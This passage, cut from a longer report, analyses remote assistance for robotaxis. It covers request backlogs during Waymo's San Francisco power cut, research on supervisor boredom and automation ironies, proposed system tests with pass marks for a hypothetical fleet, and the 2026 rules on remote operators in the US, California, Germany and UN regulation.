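| The same, with 140 agents | 95% | 14% |
| Power cut, a request after every 30 minutes of driving, 70 agents | 45% | 2% |

Doubling the staff is barely enough, while cutting the affected cars' requests to a tenth leaves the original staff with time to spare. If the agents instead answered every request in the order it arrived, cars in all the other cities would also wait about 4 minutes.

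The model assumes that an agent must handle every request, but Waymo says in its letter that "a vast majority" of requests resolve themselves before an agent provides an answer. It gives no percentage. If the figure were 80%, a car that sends a request after every 3 minutes of driving would need an agent only after every 15 minutes. Agents would then be busy about 42% of the time even during the power cut, and there would be no backlog. To need agents as often as the model assumes, a car would have to send a request after every 36 seconds of driving.

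That correction may be too generous, because an agent might already have spent time on a request when the car withdraws it. The share of requests that resolve themselves could also fall at dark signals, the situation that matters here, because a car that needs a human to confirm its choice there may not be able to settle the question by itself. If that share dropped from 80% to zero, the agents' work would increase fivefold without any increase in requests.

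The San Francisco figures are also puzzling. At 30 seconds per answer, the 70 agents could have handled 140 requests a minute, or 1,593 in about 11 minutes. There may have been many more requests than long stops, or each answer may have taken much longer than 30 seconds. Waymo also matches each request to an agent with the right certification, so perhaps only some of the 70 could help. Without the number of requests, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

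### How stopped cars block one another

The model also leaves out the effect of a stopped car on the traffic around it. If a robotaxi stops at a junction, the cars behind it stop too. Some of those may be robotaxis that also ask for help, so the backlog can create more requests.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith mentions pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He points out that someone may have to free particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. Confirming that it is safe to go doesn't help a car at the back of a jam while the one at the front is still waiting. Smith also suspects that companies sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many, which could make delays spiral. He presents this as speculation about San Francisco.

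The designer has to judge a fallback manoeuvre by what happens when much of the fleet performs it at once. Stopping for a few minutes at a dark junction is cautious for one car on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars doing it can block traffic across a city and delay ambulances.

### Fewer requests, more staff or fewer cars

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests, which in the model works much better than hiring. It updated its software to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that letting the cars proceed without the human check could have resolved the jams.

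But fewer checks also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. KQED reports that Waymo told the city its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident. Even if none of these crossings led to a collision, 7,000 is too few to rule out a rate of one collision in about 2,300 crossings. A human had also confirmed some of the crossings, so the record is weaker evidence about cars that decide alone.

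Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, lead author of the review of operator capacity, wants the US government to regulate remote operations and ensure that companies have backup for a catastrophic failure. Waymo told the city that it can add agents to meet demand and has improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not say how many people it had added. Keeping 70 trained people available within minutes for a rare event is expensive. Some extra staff would be useful whatever the software does, because a fire crew with a blocked street also needs someone to answer the phone. A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to ensure that first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds.

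The third option is to take cars off the road before the agents fall behind. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. In the model, keeping the 70 agents busy no more than 70% of the time would mean leaving only about 215 of the 800 cars in the dark district. A company would have to remove cars early, since cars already stuck in a jam cannot leave.

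Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports him, because Waymo kept the service running while it relied on a bad forecast of when the power would return. A limit based on how busy the agents are would not have needed a forecast. But the confirmation checks were part of the system's design, so management does not explain everything. Koopman and Cummings both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

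### Later failures in 2026

Waymo's fleet passed 4,000 cars after the power cut, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation. At the February ratio, a fleet that size would need about 93 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves. That trend lowers the ordinary workload, but it is a poor guide to how many cars will request help at once in an emergency.

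Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that robotaxis idling in gridlock during the Fourth of July holiday ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Neither an update for dark signals nor a remote agent can help a car with an empty battery, so someone has to go and fetch it. A car that at first needs only an answer from a remote agent can therefore end up needing a tow truck if it waits long enough to drain its battery.

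In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused jams during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The two events suggest that fixing one shared cause leaves the fleet exposed to others, though neither tests whether the new software handles dark signals better. Pausing the service works for causes nobody anticipated, but in both December and November the company did it only after cars were blocking traffic.

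## Keeping the supervisor able to use the freed attention

Requests overwhelm supervisors during a power cut, but on most days a vehicle that drives itself well leaves its supervisor with hours in which little happens. Advocates of separating the two loops expect people to spend that time on goals, priorities and unusual cases. Experiments show that people can do this in short, busy sessions, but it is harder during long, quiet shifts.

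### What the automation frees

A person who steers by hand has to look, judge and correct about once a second, or 3,600 times an hour. Each correction is easy, but together they leave no long stretch of time to compare routes or ask whether the trip still makes sense. If software steers and the person answers 12 questions an hour at 20 seconds each, the answers take 4 minutes and leave the other 56 minutes free.

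The person gains those 56 minutes only if they can stop watching the steering. At Level 2, drivers must still watch the road, and it is unclear how much the automation relieves them. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, carried out a meta-analysis because earlier studies had produced mixed results on mental workload and on whether drivers looked away from the road more under partial automation. Some had found an unsuitable level of workload, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving.

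### What people did with the time

The first experiment with OPS-USERS, the simulator in which one person supervises four vehicles, tested whether human guidance improves on the software's own plans. Cummings and colleagues compared two ways of supervising. The nine participants who had reviewed plans when prompted could change them and add their own searches. For comparison, a single operator ran 27 sessions, accepting every plan, usually within half a second, and never adding a search.

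| Measure | Result with human guidance, compared with obedience |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 s, no significant difference at 120 s |
| Targets found | At least 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that found targets were tracked | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The planner's limits explain much of this pattern. The computation needed to plan a search path grows exponentially with the path's length, so each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead. A vehicle could keep searching nearby while a more promising area on the far side of the map went unsearched. A person could see the whole map, send a vehicle to that area, and judge when an area was worth searching again.

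Tracking requires working out where several moving targets will be, which vehicle can reach each one and when it must return. The software does this in under a second and kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time, so people had little to add. Guidance also had little to improve in destroying targets, because that followed fixed rules apart from the human decision to fire.

The 50% gain is the top of the range and applies to good operators, since the comparison excluded the 22 participants who had performed worse. The gain also depends on the planner, because one that looked further ahead might leave less for a person to contribute. The sessions were busy and lasted 10 minutes, so participants had little chance to get bored.

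### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why an operator's job may get harder as the automation gets better. The paper is mainly about industrial plants where an operator watches automatic controllers and takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore keeps the hardest tasks but loses the practice that the easy ones provided.

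Manual skill is the first thing operators lose when they stop practising. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate around the target. According to Bainbridge, the gain and timing of an operator's actions become less refined without practice. Gain and timing also determine whether a delayed loop is stable, so an operator who takes over after months of watching may make the process swing, and may not be able to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing it. This happens when the process is already behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual.

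Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills that operators had learned by running the process by hand, and that the next generation would lack them. Remote supervisors of robotaxis may be in a similar position, since many have years of ordinary driving experience.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also has to check decisions that the company gave to a computer because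 it makes them faster and better than a person, so in real time the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

A good inner loop can hide a fault. Suppose one of a car's tyres is slowly losing air and pulling the car to the right. The steering controller turns the wheel a little further left every minute, and the car stays in the middle of its lane. A supervisor who watches only the car's position sees nothing wrong until the controller cannot turn the wheel any further. Bainbridge recommends that the automation also monitor for unusual control movements like these, and that its failures be obvious.

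She argued from experience and a few studies, and some of her claims have held up better than others. In their debate on shared control, De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence that automation erodes driving skills. Researchers have done much more testing of the claim about watching.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Boredom is a familiar problem for drone crews. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who called 90% of the job "sheer boredom", such as spending 12 hours watching a house until someone walks out. They also mention Northwest Airlines flight 188, whose crew overshot Minneapolis, their destination, by 150 miles in 2009.

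Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied the problem with a four-hour version of OPS-USERS that required a response only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Thirty people took part in groups of three and could talk, read or use their phones. Video recordings showed that they paid no attention to the simulation 44% of the time, full attention 34% of the time, and divided attention the rest of the time. They paid full attention less often as the hours passed.

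The best performer spent most of the session attending to the simulation. The second-best scored only 1% lower, although he was distracted for much longer (published figures range from almost a third of the time to about 45%). He debated politics with another participant for a long stretch, but turned back to the screen about 42 times an hour while doing so. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

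Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. That is plausible for a search mission, where leaving a target waiting for a minute and a half usually does little harm. Switching efficiently would be useless to a driver who has 2 to 4 seconds to react, as the operator in Tempe did. How much distraction is acceptable therefore depends on how long the most urgent human decision can wait.

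Researchers also disagree about why attention fails. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describe two explanations. Hancock blames the displays in typical laboratory experiments, which bore people and make them feel they have no control, faults that real equipment need not have. Warm and colleagues argue that even a well-designed display doesn't remove the problem, because automation turns active control into monitoring. The four-hour experiment fits Warm's view somewhat better, because participants' attention declined even though they had a detailed map and could redirect the vehicles whenever they liked.

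But when Mkrtchyan and colleagues later ran two similar four-hour sessions with each of nine MIT students, the students were distracted only 12% of the time. The task required them to be busy about 2% of the time, but they gave themselves extra work and were busy nearly 15%. On a questionnaire, they scored as less prone to boredom than the average American, although their scores did not predict how well they performed. A company cannot assume that its staff will resemble either group.

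### More automation and recovery from failure

If people pay less attention to automation that does more, they should also cope worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a step, or took over a later step, in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

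As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The degree of automation had an average correlation of about 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a failure, so the benefit was more consistent than the harm. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, and self-driving vehicles both choose actions and carry them out.

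Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and found no such trade-off. In an earlier reply to another critic, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. On this view, laboratory results cannot predict how people will perform in complex work, so designers should draw their principles from observing that work.

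Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 studies lacked real operators in complex settings, but they reject the nuclear experiment as a test of the lumberjack effect. In that experiment a valve failed to close, but the software that helped the operators kept working. The experiment measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current values. It also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings of how far they had fallen out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

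A blocked road is like the stuck valve in the nuclear experiment, because something has gone wrong outside the software and working software can help the supervisor deal with it. The experiment therefore gives some reason for optimism about blocked roads. It did not test failures of the software itself, such as classifying a pedestrian as a vehicle, which is the kind of failure that killed Elaine Herzberg.

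Despite the dispute, Johnson (2025), in a conference paper on industrial work, treats the trade-off as established and discusses intermediate or adaptive automation as a way to reduce it. Adaptive automation gives the person more to do when the workload is low and less when it is high.

### Watching continuously or waiting for a call

A supervisor can watch a vehicle continuously or do something else until it requests help. Watching continuously requires staying alert through long quiet periods. A supervisor who waits for requests avoids this, but starts each one without knowing what has been happening.

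Noticing the call and understanding the scene take 13 of the 20 seconds assumed earlier for a response. A supervisor who has been following events can skip both steps and respond in 7 seconds.

| | Watcher who is attentive | Watcher who is distracted | Supervisor on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car asks for help | 7 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| The car makes a mistake and does not ask | 7 s, if the watcher spots it | No response | No response |

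If watchers are distracted 44% of the time, as in the first four-hour experiment, they will be unaware of the situation when 44% of requests arrive, and their average response will take about 13 seconds. For decisions that can wait a minute, the difference between their response time and that of a supervisor on call hardly matters, and the supervisor on call can look after many more cars. If only 10 seconds are available, an attentive watcher might help and a supervisor on call cannot, but a watcher who is distracted 44% of the time is a poor safeguard against a crash.

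The bottom row gives the stronger argument for keeping a person watching. A supervisor on call is useful only if the vehicle can detect when it needs help. Uber's car in Tempe alerted its operator too late, and the Cruise car in San Francisco moved off without waiting for anyone. A developer should therefore remove the person watching only after showing that the vehicle can detect the situations it cannot handle.

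Little direct evidence exists on how long a cold start takes. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Waymo puts the whole exchange with a remote agent at "a matter of seconds". The two figures are compatible because the plant operator needs to know more about the past. A picture shows that a lorry is blocking a lane, while the state of a chemical plant depends on what happened over the previous hours. A crash scene where police have been redirecting traffic for ten minutes is somewhere in between, since an agent who sees only the latest image may miss an instruction an officer gave a minute ago.

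There is even less evidence on errors, since robotaxi companies have published little about how often their agents misread a scene. In the Austin school bus case, a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo car that the bus's signals were not active. A cold start might have contributed, because someone who had seen the bus stop and its lights come on would have been less likely to make that mistake. But the confusing question could equally explain the error. The take-over experiments also showed that people can respond quickly and still understand the traffic poorly.

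Supervisors on call also lose time to interruptions. Suppose they do other work between requests and need 30 seconds to find their place again after each one. With twelve requests an hour, they would lose 6 minutes this way, more than the 4 minutes they spend answering.

### Remedies

Most research assumes that the person will keep watching and looks for ways to help them do it. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, sorted the recommendations of influential studies into six groups. About 70% or more of the studies recommended designs that support people's understanding or use cues from the task and surroundings. Around half recommended training and selection, or less use of the automation. Fewer than about 5% recommended avoiding the watching role altogether, as an on-call arrangement does. These percentages do not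 measure whether the recommendations work.

**Useful secondary tasks.** People with too little to do will find something else to do, as both four-hour experiments showed, so a company may as well give them useful work. In the first of those experiments, people who interacted more with the system found targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets less well, possibly because the extra changes disrupted the planner. Reviewing past requests or preparing for tomorrow's road closures would avoid that risk because neither changes what the vehicles are doing. The work must also be easy to drop, although the extra second or so that drivers need when holding a phone, a serious delay at the wheel, is a small one for an adviser with a minute to spare.

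The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cites suggests rotating watchers often, but each newcomer has to learn the current situation. If watchers change every 30 minutes and each newcomer needs 15 minutes alongside the previous one, the company pays for 45 minutes of work to get 30 minutes of cover. If the newcomer needs 30 minutes, the company pays for 60. Supervisors on call can take breaks easily because they carry almost no context from one request to the next, but they also need rotation less because sustained watching is less of a problem for them.

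Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that is impossible. The case for this rests mostly on her reasoning that unused skills fade, and it is strongest for remote drivers and people behind the wheel of test cars. A remote assistant who never steers needs practice at judging unusual scenes instead. A simulator can present rare events but not faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends also teaching general problem-solving strategies. She warns against making the real automation fail more often to keep people alert, because they will stop trusting it.

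Car makers already monitor drivers' attention, but often crudely. In a sample of seven Level 2 systems from around 2017, Cabrall and colleagues found that most judged attention from the steering, and only General Motors used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's system had the most stages of warning and began to slow the car about 30 seconds after the first one. A car at 30 m/s travels 900 metres in that time. Newer systems may respond sooner, but neither a hand on the wheel nor eyes on the road show that the driver understands the traffic.

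Regular reminders are a simpler alternative, but they had no significant effect on attention or performance in the one experiment described here that tested them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues played chimes during one of each student's two sessions, more often at some times than others, to encourage students to keep returning to the screen. Average scores were slightly lower with the chimes, and some students were confused to hear a reminder when they were already watching.

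The researchers see some promise in the results of the most distracted student, whose attention rose and fell with the chimes. He scored above the group's average in the session with chimes and below it in the one without. But his case is weak support, because his own score was lower with the chimes and that session was also his first. Most of the nine participants were attentive anyway, so the experiment could not show whether chimes help a group that is distracted nearly half the time. Reminders that sound only when a person has stopped paying attention might work better, but the researchers did not test them.

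Software can shorten the cold start by sending a short briefing with each request that explains what led to it. For the police officer at the crash scene, the briefing might replay the officer's last few gestures and list what the car is unsure about and what it will do if nobody answers. According to slides published by NASA on automation in general, transparency helps people stay aware of the situation and can reduce the problems that occur when automation fails. This supports the idea but does not show how much time a briefing would save a robotaxi supervisor. If a briefing cut the time needed to understand a scene from 10 seconds to 5, the whole response would take 15 seconds instead of 20.

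A briefing can also mislead. Suppose the software misdescribes the scene in 2% of requests, and agents accept the wrong description half the time. Briefings would then lead to wrong answers on 1% of requests. In the fleet assumed earlier, which sends 50 requests a minute, that is one every two minutes, although the cars' own checks would catch some of them. Showing the recorded images before the software's interpretation would let agents form their own view. It would also take back some of the time the briefing was meant to save, so this order makes most sense for questions that the car cannot check for itself, such as whether a school bus has its signals on.

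## Testing the whole system and the rules that apply

A robotaxi service can fail even if the car passes every track test and its supervisors pass every exam. Testing either one separately means assuming how the other will behave, and some faults appear only when those assumptions are wrong.

### A fault that separate tests miss

A hypothetical company runs 600 robotaxis in one city, with 12 remote agents on duty. Each car needs help about once an hour, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. The cars send 10 requests a minute and the agents can answer 24, so the agents are busy 42% of the time.

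Suppose each car repeats its request every minute until it gets an answer, and the agents' software treats each repeat as a new request. When engineers test the car alone, a script answers at once, so the car never repeats a request. When they test the agents alone, the agents work through a fixed list and keep up easily.

If the two are connected and a network fault delays answers by more than two minutes, each car asks three times and the agents receive 30 requests a minute. The backlog keeps growing after the network recovers, because cars repeat their requests while they wait. Merging the repeated requests is a simple fix, but someone has to notice the problem first.

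The Austin school bus violation also arose in the exchange between car and agent. The car stopped correctly, then left because the agent gave it a wrong answer. A test that supplied only correct answers would not have revealed this problem.

### Six tests in order

The test programme starts with one car and one person on a closed track and ends with the whole fleet, so that testers can find as many problems as possible in the cheap tests before starting the expensive ones.

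| Test | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Add delay step by step | Distance from the intended path, steering reversals, stopping distance | The car weaves, or the driver speeds up as control gets worse |
| Change goals repeatedly | Time to settle after the last change, size of each correction | Cars keep turning back, or a district swings between surplus and shortage |
| Cut the link | Distance travelled before stopping, place of the stop, behaviour when the link returns | The car stops on a railway crossing, or carries out an old command after reconnecting |
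| Send a wrong or outdated instruction | Share of bad and good instructions rejected, and the agent's next step | The car obeys a bad instruction, or the agent sends it again |
| Trigger many requests at once | Longest wait, number of cars standing in traffic, time to answer emergency calls | The queue keeps growing, or outlasts the event by hours |
| Break a long quiet shift with an urgent event | Time to a correct answer, compared with the start of the shift | The agent answers late, or quickly but wrongly |

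The pass marks below are for the imaginary fleet, and all of its numbers are assumptions.

The company lets agents drive a stranded car remotely at up to 10 km/h. To test the effect of delay, engineers add it in steps of 0.1 seconds without telling the driver the setting. The acceptable limit depends on how much room the car has to stop. If it must stop within 5 metres and brakes at 3 m/s², braking takes 1.3 metres. The car covers the remaining 3.7 metres in 1.3 seconds. If the driver needs one second to notice an obstacle and brake, that leaves 0.3 seconds for delay from the cameras, network and actuators. The software should refuse remote driving when the delay exceeds 0.3 seconds. Steering should remain steady even with a delay of 0.6 seconds, so that drivers are not already struggling when the software steps in.

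**Changing goals.** Engineers send new destinations at shorter and shorter intervals, then stop and wait. If journeys take up to 15 minutes, each district should have the right number of taxis 15 minutes after the last order. Engineers also show dispatchers shortages of 10, 20 and 40 taxis, using counts that are one cycle old, and record what share of the shortage each dispatcher corrects. By the earlier calculation, a dispatcher who corrects half the shortage overshoots by a quarter, while correcting all of it means the number of taxis never settles. A company that can tolerate an overshoot of a quarter should therefore limit dispatchers to correcting half the shortage, and apply that limit to each person because an average could hide one who overreacts.

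Engineers test the system by cutting the link between the car and its remote driver at random moments, sometimes in only one direction and sometimes while the car is on the wrong side of the road. If a remotely driven car brakes after missing three heartbeat signals, which are sent ten times a second, it should stop within about 2.1 metres, so 2.5 metres is a reasonable limit.

Showing that a failure is rare takes many trials. If n independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Suppose a fleet loses a link mid-manoeuvre three times a day, or about 1,100 times a year, and the company will accept at most one bad outcome a year. The company then needs to test about 3,300 link losses without a failure. Most of these tests would have to be simulated, with enough repeated on a track to check the simulator.

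**Bad instructions.** If the cars work 16 hours a day, they send 9,600 requests a day. Suppose agents get 1% of the answers wrong, and one wrong answer in 20 would be dangerous to obey. That makes almost five dangerous answers a day, or about 1,750 a year. To obey no more than one a year, the cars have to reject 99.94% of them, and showing this takes about 5,300 trials without a failure.

Cars might reach that mark for paths, but probably not for factual questions, where they have less to check an answer against. For those questions, the company has to change the procedure, for example by keeping the car stopped until a second agent agrees. A car only has to compare two times to detect an expired instruction, so accepting even one is a fault. The test must also include good instructions, or a car that rejects everything will pass.

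In a **surge test**, real agents answer requests from simulated cars at a time the company does not announce beforehand. Suppose 200 of the cars are in a district that can lose power all at once. San Francisco officials counted stoppages of two minutes or more, so two minutes is a natural limit. In that time, the 12 agents can finish 48 requests. About 20 of those are the fleet's ordinary work, which leaves room for about 28 more.

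The agents cannot help all 200 cars at once, so the company has to show that the cars can cope in another way, such as with software that crosses dark junctions by itself. For the agents to be busy no more than 70% of the time, each of the 200 cars can request help only about once every 20 minutes. If each car requested help after every 3 minutes of driving, the cars would stand still 74% of the time.

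Emergency calls make this harder. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the San Francisco power cut. If 31 calls reach this company at random over two hours and each lasts 10 minutes, it needs at least six agents to answer 95% of them within 30 seconds, according to a standard queueing formula. The other six agents could then answer 12 requests a minute, barely more than the company receives on an ordinary day.

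One test simulates an emergency during a quiet night shift. The company runs 30 cars that each need help once every 10 hours, so a single agent gets three requests an hour. In the sixth hour, a simulated car reports that it has hit someone. If the agent has 60 seconds to give a correct answer, the pass mark should apply to the slowest agents. If 59 agents each face one such event and all succeed, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of events would go well. But a company with 12 posts to fill around the clock might employ only about 50 agents, and they will talk to one another, so it would have to vary the event and spread the test over months. Even then, up to one event in 20 could go wrong, so the car must be safe without an answer.

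The company should then combine the tests, since a power cut can also take down the mobile network. Parts of such a programme already exist. Bulletin.ch's *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (2026) describes Swiss work in which researchers drew up requirements for each level of remote operation, for events such as network failures and faulty sensors, and for cybersecurity, which had 193 requirements of its own. They checked the requirements against scenarios, on a test track and with simulated attacks.

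### What outsiders can check

Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors examined training and working practices, spent several days watching operations, and confirmed that the programme followed a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. In a separate audit, they reviewed how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that its cars are safe enough for public roads.

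The announcement contains no response times, error rates or results under heavy load. A month later, the power cut produced a backlog of requests. The audit may still have been sound, because a company can follow a good procedure for ordinary requests and still have too few agents for an extraordinary number. But it checked the operation at only one point in time, against the industry's own standard. Techyes (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, the self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, as saying that "what we do not have is ongoing independent oversight" of Waymo's remote operations. He also pointed to a Waymo car that ran a red light because of a remote worker's error.

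Senator Markey's 14 questions produced more facts, including the delays and staffing figures given earlier. But all seven companies refused to reveal how often humans help their cars, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how busy the agents are, and for Waymo they can calculate only an upper limit. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle at most 2.8 requests an hour for each of 3,000 cars, but the actual rate could be far lower.

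The number alone could also mislead. A company can reduce it by making its cars guess instead of asking for help, which might be more dangerous. It would be more useful to publish the number of requests in the busiest hour, the longest waits and the share of wrong answers.

New reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) will fill part of the gap. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it blocked emergency workers and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. That last item could reveal a surge. But a stop counts only if the car cannot continue and someone has to retrieve or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for eight minutes, then leaves after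 an agent responds, does not count. Many of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco might not have counted either, since people had to move only about 60 cars in person.

### Rules in force and proposed

The table covers the position in late 2026.

| Rule | Delay on the link | Response time | Staffing | Operator location | Surge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | None |
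| California, remote assistance and driving | No limit | 30 s for emergency officials, no limit for requests from cars | Company describes its method, no minimum | No limit | None in the rules on remote staff |
| Markey's promised bill | Would set a standard | Not announced | Not announced | Would set a standard | Not announced |
| German remote-driving ordinance | 200 ms for video, according to a supplier | Driver already in control | One driver for each car being driven | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
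| UN Regulation No. 157 | Does not apply | At least 10 s for a driver on board | One driver on board | In the car | None |

**United States.** Roughly half the states have their own laws on self-driving cars, according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*. Congress is considering several ways to replace or add to them. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) describes a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act that would override state restrictions and create a national store of safety data. The article mentions no rule for remote staff, so the bill could weaken California's rules without replacing them with anything similar. Two earlier versions of the bill failed.

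In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a bill with standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, the delay on the link, and reporting. Markey does not appear to have introduced it yet. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Its supporters want national standards to stop driverless vehicles from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

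On 28 April 2026, California adopted the most detailed of the American rules described here. The California DMV requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many agents must be available. Agents may answer only the types of request they have trained for, and they must be able to immobilise a car. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these duties from test fleets to commercial ones.

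Remote drivers face stricter conditions than remote assistants. They need a permit and must have held a licence for three years, and their employer must assess the risk of fatigue. Assistants need only a valid licence. The DMV told the Assembly's committee that a foreign licence counts, so assistants can work from overseas.

Since 1 July 2026, the rules have required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the rules, also gives a company two minutes to order its fleet out of an area after an official's request.

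In California, a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a driver before it can test them without one. This requirement is a poor test of surges, when many cars need help at the same moment, because a few cars could cover the distance without ever waiting for an agent. If problems appear later, the DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it operates, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

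The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) covers remote driving in Germany. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and allows trials on public roads for five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The 200-millisecond limit comes from *Teleoperation Takes the Wheel*, a blog post by Soliton Systems, which sells software for meeting that limit.

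UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically while a driver stays ready to take over. If the driver does not respond to a take-over request, the car must wait at least 10 seconds before starting a fallback manoeuvre, except in an emergency. That is several times the average take-over time, but the regulation does not cover remote supervisors. UN work on driverless vehicles relies mainly on safety cases and audits, which is closer to California's approach than to a fixed limit on delay.

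### The dispute over fixed limits

Companies argue that the car is still responsible for its own safety, so a slow answer delays the car but does not cause a crash. Waymo's safety chief told senators that its cars are ten times less likely than human drivers to be in a collision with serious injuries, CBS News reported. Even if that figure is right, it does not measure how often the cars block a street.

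Industry groups also fear that rules will block useful services or become outdated. According to a freight-industry entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026), the requirements in the draft ordinance would probably keep hauliers from using remote driving at all. Tesla's Lars Moravy complains in Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws* that federal rules have not kept pace with the technology.

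The companies could make a better argument from the imaginary fleet. If a law required one agent for every 20 cars, the company would need 30 agents. They would be busy 17% of the time on an ordinary day, which would leave them bored for most of the year. In the surge, with a request after every 3 minutes of driving, even 30 agents would be slightly too few, so the law would still fail in the emergency.

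Critics reply that without limits each company decides what is safe. Markey's office objects that delays vary widely between companies and that no federal standard defines which are acceptable. The companies also withhold the data needed to judge them by results, which makes a fixed limit attractive because an inspector can check it. In Lobbyregister's *Praxisorientierte Implementierung des Ordnungsrahmens Teleoperiertes Fahren im Sinne der Verkehrssicherheit* (2025), DEKRA asks for independent checks of remotely driven vehicles, although as a testing company it would profit from them.

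Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, fits neither camp. He told the Senate hearing that "we can't have static standards" because the bar has to keep rising, and he wants more oversight of the companies.

The critics are right about remote driving, where delay is a known cause of lost control and a limit on it makes sense if the limit accounts for the vehicle's speed. In remote assistance, the main delay is the wait for an agent's answer, which a limit in milliseconds would do little to shorten.

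A better rule would limit how long a car may block traffic and require the company to show in a surge drill that its cars stay within that limit. The company could then choose between more agents, fewer cars and better software. California's 30-second rule for emergency calls already works this way, except that the company certifies its own compliance. A regulator could check the company's claim by having dispatchers call during a drill. The regulator should also choose the cause of each surge without telling the company in advance, since a company that expects dark traffic signals may prepare only for those and still fail in a flood.
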